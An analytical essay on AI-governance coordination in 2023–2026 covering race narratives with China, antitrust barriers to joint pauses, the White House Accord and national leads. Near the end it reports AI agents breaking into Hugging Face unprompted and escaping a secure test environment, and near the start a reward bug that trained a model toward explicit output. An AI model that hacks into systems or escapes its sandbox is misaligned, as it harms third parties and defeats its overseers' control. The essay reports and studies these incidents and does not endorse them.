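*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a March 2026 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), suggests that failure could also result from an extremely incompetent human response. Its author thinks AI safety researchers have neglected this possibility. In one example, a bug at OpenAI reversed the sign of the reward used in training. Human reviewers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write the most explicit text it could. The staff were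 asleep and found out only after the training run had finished.

No rival forced that mistake on OpenAI, so an agreement to slow down would not necessarily have prevented it. Such examples weaken stories in which every firm manages its own systems well and only the bargaining fails. They do not show that incompetence makes a catastrophe more likely overall, because clumsy developers may also cause early, visible accidents, which Martin and Clarke thought could lead to a moratorium. The post's examples are also poor evidence about whether governments can negotiate, since they concern mistakes inside companies.

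### How the race with China became a reason to avoid rules

In Christiano's story of April 2021, American officials refuse to slow down because China might not. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue in The Wire China that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. By their account, most of its influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, its leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and there is no sign of a giant state project to build it. They say the race is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. They also see strong Chinese interest in cooperating on risks, and cite a safety cooperation framework that a new Chinese association proposed in early 2025.

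Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in spring 2026 and based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, traces how the idea of an AI race with China spread. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors while they questioned him about a privacy scandal. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than thirty times.

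Companies may be right about a claim they profit from, so the evidence about China is more important. Transformer reports that the country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and that the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. The government had made no concerted effort to put computing power under central control. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but they are working with far less money. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

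This evidence covers China's choices so far, and its leaders could change course if an American company came close to AGI. It is also more relevant to a race to build one decisive system than to the multipolar stories. The AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI through every industry, which is how delegation happens in those stories. China may compete hard to automate its factories and offices even if it has no interest in being first to AGI.

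If the race is largely a mistaken belief, correcting that belief would remove an obstacle to restraint without a treaty. But believing in a race can create one. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the American AI plan, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who argued for safety rules. An American official who then saw fewer safety rules in China would take this as proof that the race was real.

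According to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson thinks the contest with China largely explains why the United States does not regulate the race among its own companies, and that those companies cannot be controlled without an agreement between the two countries. On Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, by contrast, Washington could act first, because China is not waiting to overtake it. Both could be partly right if American politicians will accept domestic rules only after a treaty has reassured them about a threat they had overestimated.

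Others question whether there are only two sides. The Bennett School of Public Policy's essay collection *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) challenges the picture of a zero-sum contest between two superpowers. He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, warn that this picture may misrepresent how AI capabilities are distributed around the world, and call for research on other countries. Abandoning the two-sided picture may ease tensions, but it also removes an assumption behind Shulman's hope for an agreement, which was that very few powers would have to be satisfied.

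### How quickly a cautious country would fall behind

The strongest argument for racing is that the winner could dominate everyone else permanently. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* calls an AI that would make this possible "Decisive Strategic Advantage Artificial Intelligence", to distinguish it from the many other kinds of AI a country might want. If no such system is within reach, the loser of the race suffers only an ordinary disadvantage, so a country risks much less by being cautious.

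Anthropic took the danger of losing seriously in a May 2026 paper that presented two possible outcomes for 2028, one with a commanding American lead and one in which China had kept pace. Anthropic argued that a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks. Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputed this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding had studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they took decades to spread. Electricity changed armies slowly, and mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding also argued that China is worse than the United States at adopting new technology, noting that its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.

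This is some of the best evidence against Christiano's claim that a state that slows down will rapidly fall behind. If an army takes twenty years to adopt a technology at a steady pace, a one-year pause sets it back by only 5% of the process. If adoption takes a few months, a rival can finish before the pause ends. Slow adoption would also give governments more time to notice a Production Web forming.

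AI might spread faster than electricity did, because it can do part of the work of installing itself. Ding responds to this possibility in the newsletter by describing an experiment at OpenAI, in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. The example shows that reorganising around AI takes effort, but also that a small team can delegate all its coding. One reader complained that, apart from a single sentence, Ding had dismissed the possibility that AI could rapidly improve itself.

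Anthropic also worried that a close race would discourage companies from acting responsibly. Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would be safer, and cites an older formal model by Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, when teams keep their progress private, adding more teams increases the danger if capability is low but reduces it if capability is higher. The model therefore doesn't support reducing the number of competitors as a general rule.

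Anthropic's remedy was tighter controls on the chips China can obtain. ChinAI points out that this could undermine cooperation on safety, especially if inspectors later want to rely on the chips to verify how developers are using them. Controls may also push China to build its own advanced chips sooner. The United States would then have to persuade China to put monitoring equipment into hardware that no American company had designed or sold.

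## 2023 to 2026: What firms and states have managed to agree

Companies and governments reached several agreements about AI between 2023 and 2026, almost all of which commit the parties to disclose information, test their own systems or let others check them. Such agreements can raise safety standards, and auditors who already work inside a company could one day help to verify a slowdown. But a company can comply fully with an audit agreement and still train new models as fast as it can. Christiano's and Critch's stories leave out a joint limit on the pace of development or on delegation, and no group of rivals has yet tried a binding limit of either kind.

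### An open letter and a promise in Seoul

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

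Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used it well. He says that year's models could not deceive people in any significant way or act coherently on their own, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

If Felstead is right, good inspectors might have made a pause possible in 2023. But if most laboratory heads thought as Amodei did, inspectors would have changed nothing, because the laboratories saw no gain from pausing together.

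Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Several signatories, among them Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published their frameworks around the deadline of February 2025. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges its own models, and nobody can penalise a company that breaks its commitments. If one company stopped under its own framework, its rivals could carry on under theirs.

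### An accord that leaves the pace alone

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI) with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business. The companies accepted four layers of control, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider assess it as well, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

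A company can do all this without slowing down or limiting which decisions its customers hand to the models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no dates until the White House published some after a meeting in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to hold the first meeting of its board committee. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish, so a company that hires one by 31 December would keep its promise even if the report took two years.

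The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The nuclear industry's own inspectors, whom Askell and her colleagues cited as a success, had the backing of a government regulator that could impose sanctions. The AI auditors have no such backing so far. Two other terms may matter more in the long run. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, and they acknowledged that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense.

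The six signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. They also do not include the banks, manufacturers and government offices that would do most of the delegating in Critch's stories.

### Company leaders ask for a slower race

In 2026 the heads of the leading companies began to say openly that they would like to go slower. In June, as Felstead reports, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories had asked the American government, in a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to help build tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

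Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. It makes three proposals:

- Every leading company should give outside evaluators continuous access like that of an employee, so that they can check the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
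- Democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe, not halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to work on alignment. Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably on the same day.

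This resembles the boards in Critch's stories, each of which wishes the others would stop. Nobody in the stories acts on that wish. Here four competitors stated it publicly within a day, which suggests that silence between rivals is less of an obstacle than his readers might suppose. But only the first proposal, which any company could carry out alone, has led to a definite commitment. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. The companies have not published a joint limit on the rate of progress.

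Rivals also have reason to look closely at the terms. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should not regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its head proposed to slow it. Anthropic had just reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. If every company slowed down by the same proportion, the company in front would stay there for longer. Maurer found that governments have often sought arms control partly for this sort of advantage and that agreements succeeded anyway. A deal is therefore still possible, though companies further back may ask for something in return.

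By November Amodei sounded less willing to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits and that it can be built safely. This is hard to reconcile with his company's statement in June that it would expect to pause if the others did. He still wants a slower pace, and now asks legislators to impose it. His outline for a law includes compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to keep AI systems from fully taking over the design of their successors.

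Amodei also argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to avoid losing recruits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens, but points out that a company has to race towards superintelligence to lead, which encourages the others to race too.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Critch mentioned antitrust law in passing as one reason boards might fail to bargain. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined the problem at length in *AI & Antitrust* (2021), which compares the forms of safety cooperation researchers had proposed with competition law. The question reached the courts in 2026.

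Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Under the rule of reason, courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm to competition. They condemn a few kinds without considering the justification, and an agreement to limit output is a classic example. Felstead warns that a joint pause has the same form, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

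Safety may not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. A society of American engineers once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that competing on price would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where a catastrophe would fall mainly on people who were not customers. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and would pay triple damages if it lost.

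The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead uses the example of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test new models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger.

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Assurance that rivals will stop |
|---|---|---|
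| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Little |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work | Considerable |
| The companies sign a formal agreement with one another | High, because a court may condemn it outright | The most |

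Felstead explains that firm commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties make a pause effective, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that the companies had an agreement.

Adding the legal cost to the two-firm game makes joint restraint harder to reach. With a shared loss of 3, a firm earned 3 from joint restraint and 2 from cheating on a restrained rival, and it had to be 50% sure of its rival before holding back. If joint restraint also brings an expected legal cost of 0.5, the firm must be about 67% sure. If the cost is more than 1, cheating earns more even when the rival is certain to hold back, and the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma again. They can avoid the cost by holding back separately, but then neither has the other's promise.

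Four people who pay for chatbot subscriptions sued in federal court in California on 18 September. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they argue the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly on the day of Amodei's essay, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They want the court to forbid competitors from agreeing among themselves on how fast to go. They do not object if a company decides on its own to slow down. They also do not object if companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

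The claim may well fail, because several executives can praise the same essay without agreeing on anything. It can still make company lawyers more cautious about the next conversation.

Amodei had foreseen some of this, and in his essay he asks the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would exempt the most powerful companies in history from the antitrust laws. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, in *AI & Antitrust*, and most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead reports that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already opened an inquiry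 into such guidance.

European Union law is more flexible, at least as written. It can allow an agreement that restricts competition if the agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A pause that covered only the training of the most powerful models, leaving companies free to compete on everything else, would be more likely to meet these conditions than a general halt.

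A legislature could solve the problem more simply by requiring companies to stop when a model crossed a defined threshold. Felstead writes that obeying such a statute would plainly not be a conspiracy. So antitrust law can explain why companies have not made a binding agreement in private, but it does not justify inaction by governments.

### What governments have imposed at home

In Critch's stories, officials cannot keep up with the automated companies, but in 2026 the American government could still stop an AI company from offering its models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of its next model at the government's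 request.

The order neither had nor needed a rival's consent. It is evidence that a state can restrain a leading company when it wants to, which Shulman assumed in 2021 and Critch denied in his Production Web stories. It is weaker evidence about a slowdown, because a company that withdraws a model from sale may still be training its successor.

The European Union has gone further towards limiting delegation. Its AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers, to design them so that a person can oversee and override them. In version 1c of the Production Web, countries compete for automated companies by relaxing their rules, and nobody proposes a common standard. The EU's 27 member countries have now adopted one, with fines for companies that break it.

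The EU then delayed most of the high-risk duties. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July moved them to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). European officials said that technical standards were not ready and that the rules were a burden on business. The first reason is a problem of defining limits, and the second is the kind of competitive worry Critch described. A 16-month delay is much less than a repeal, but it suggests that governments can agree on a limit and still hesitate to apply it as the date approaches.

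Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major bills that members of Congress had proposed by early December, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which makes it the closest of the three to a compulsory slowdown. Trump's attitude is an obstacle to all three bills. Huamani quotes him as saying that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

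### What governments have agreed with one another

The United States and China made their main agreement about AI during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. They agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, starting in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026; Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Wu writes that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the steps were important.

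The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

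Still, a channel of this kind is close to what the countries lack in Flash War, Critch's story in which a faulty alarm starts a war because neither country has a way to question it. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed a treaty limiting missile defences. That sequence is a reason not to dismiss a modest first step, though it does not prove that the hotline helped bring about the treaty.

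Autonomous weapons are the one area where many governments are discussing a limit on delegation itself. After 13 years of talks at the United Nations in Geneva, they agreed on 21 November to start drafting international rules and gave experts two years to produce a text. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), they left open whether the rules would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. In the remark that Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted in 2019, Bob Work implied that the United States would hold back as long as its adversaries did. The U.S. position in Geneva gives those adversaries little assurance that it would.

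Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and said that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A rule on human oversight could limit delegation, depending on its wording, but the compact is still only a plan.

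New evidence also suggests that people close to the Chinese leadership see a shared danger. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. American arguments against slowing down often assume that China's leaders would have no interest in restraint. The essay weakens that assumption, although it does not bind anyone.

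### The agreements against the four conditions

The table's columns are the four conditions that Zwetsloot and Dafoe set for norms between states. Companies need much the same conditions to rely on one another.

| Agreement or proposal | Shared definition | Agreed lines | Monitoring | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Severe risks, in general terms | Each company draws its own | Companies report on themselves | None |
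| White House Accord, 2026 | Partial: cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems | Each company sets its own minimum standards | Outside auditors, with no date for finishing | None beyond a loss of reputation |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Serious incidents, not publicly defined | No public threshold for an alert | Each side reports its own incidents | None announced |
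| UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Partial, after 13 years | A text within two years | Undecided | Undecided |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Loss of human control | Not yet written | Independent checks proposed | Not yet specified |

Most of the parties can identify a danger, and some have begun to arrange monitoring. None of the agreements sets a shared limit with a penalty for exceeding it. The measures with penalties, such as the American export-control order and Europe's AI Act, come from authorities that already have legal power over the companies concerned. Zwetsloot and Dafoe expected this difference between domestic rules and rules between rivals.

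The gaps in these agreements are less discouraging than they look, because most of the agreements were not meant to slow anyone down. A pledge to hire an auditor needs less enforcement than a pledge to give up revenue, because there is little incentive to break it.

They are also little evidence of what would happen if rivals did try a binding joint slowdown. Nobody knows how often companies or states would cheat, how soon inspectors would notice, or whether the others would respond with a measured penalty or abandon the deal. The parties have had reasons for not trying other than a belief that it would fail. The 2023 laboratories saw little point in a pause, the 2026 companies fear a lawsuit, and Trump opposes strong regulation at home. Of these reasons, only the fear of a lawsuit has much to do with whether an agreement would work once the parties wanted one.

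### How much time a lead can buy

Christiano wrote that states which slow down "will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". The United States is well placed to test that claim because it would start with a lead. On 6 November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy but makes far fewer advanced chips.

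The estimate compares two sites, and the gap between the countries may be smaller. The best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones. Since China has so much less computing power, it is probably staying that close by learning a good deal from the methods Americans publish and the products they release. It would lose part of that help if the United States slowed down.

Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees. However the leader spreads out the delay, it cannot gain more time for safety work than its lead without being overtaken, unless the follower slows down too. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and both countries normally make one month of progress each month. If the United States halves its pace, China catches up after 16 months, during which the United States has made eight months of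 progress and gained eight months for safety work. If it stops completely, China catches up after eight months, and the gain is again eight months.

Amodei wants "an extra year or two". A lead of some months is too short for that, which helps explain why he also supports talks with China and tighter export controls on chips, either of which could lengthen the time available. If China had fewer chips and no newer American models to learn from, and so progressed at half its usual pace, a complete American stop would gain 16 months in the example instead of eight. But the controls could undermine the talks, as ChinAI warned.

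A state that paused without a lead would quickly fall behind by one measure. Felstead cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of software task an AI system can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, if two countries started level and one paused for a year, the other's systems would be able to complete tasks about eight times as long. How soon this gap would affect wealth or military power depends on how fast firms and armies adopt new models. Ding's history of earlier technologies suggests that adoption can take decades.

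In June, Anthropic lost the use of its two best models for 19 days, and in September Karpf still described it as winning. This is weak evidence that a company can be interrupted briefly without falling behind, and it reveals little about a pause of a year. Anthropic was also not the only company held back, since OpenAI limited a release around the same time.

### After the break-in at Hugging Face

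In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, though nobody had asked them to attack it. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) found that about 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI called the break-in a warning shot, and it fits the definition fairly well, although the harm was slight. Amodei concedes that the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt, but he argues that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could have caused a catastrophe.

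Amodei names the break-in as one of two things that persuaded him to call for a slower pace. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Within about ten weeks of the break-in, six companies had signed the White House Accord, whose terms include ensuring that models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways. Mascellino connects that wording to a series of incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

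A warning shot did produce an agreement, and quickly by the standards of arms control. But the parties agreed to monitor and audit, and the agreement's most specific clause addresses the kind of failure that had just occurred. The manager in Christiano's example, who extends the review period each time an employee fakes the figures, also corrects only the problems already seen.

The warning also failed to persuade Trump, who said in September that efforts to limit AI were part of a "conspiracy" and then signed an accord that left the companies to police themselves. Three days before the signing, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a secure test environment again and that the company was pausing training for the second time. OpenAI was responding to its own fault, and its pause did not oblige any rival to stop.

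Courts may add a penalty that the accord lacks. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that weak safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A large award would give every developer under the state's jurisdiction a reason to take more care, whether or not its rivals had promised anything.

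In September 2026, Amodei worried that a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet by some point between March and September 2027. Under the accord, the companies should have hired auditors by then, but the auditors don't have to have reported. Europe's rules on high-risk systems start in December 2027, and the experts in Geneva have until late 2028 to finish their draft on autonomous weapons.
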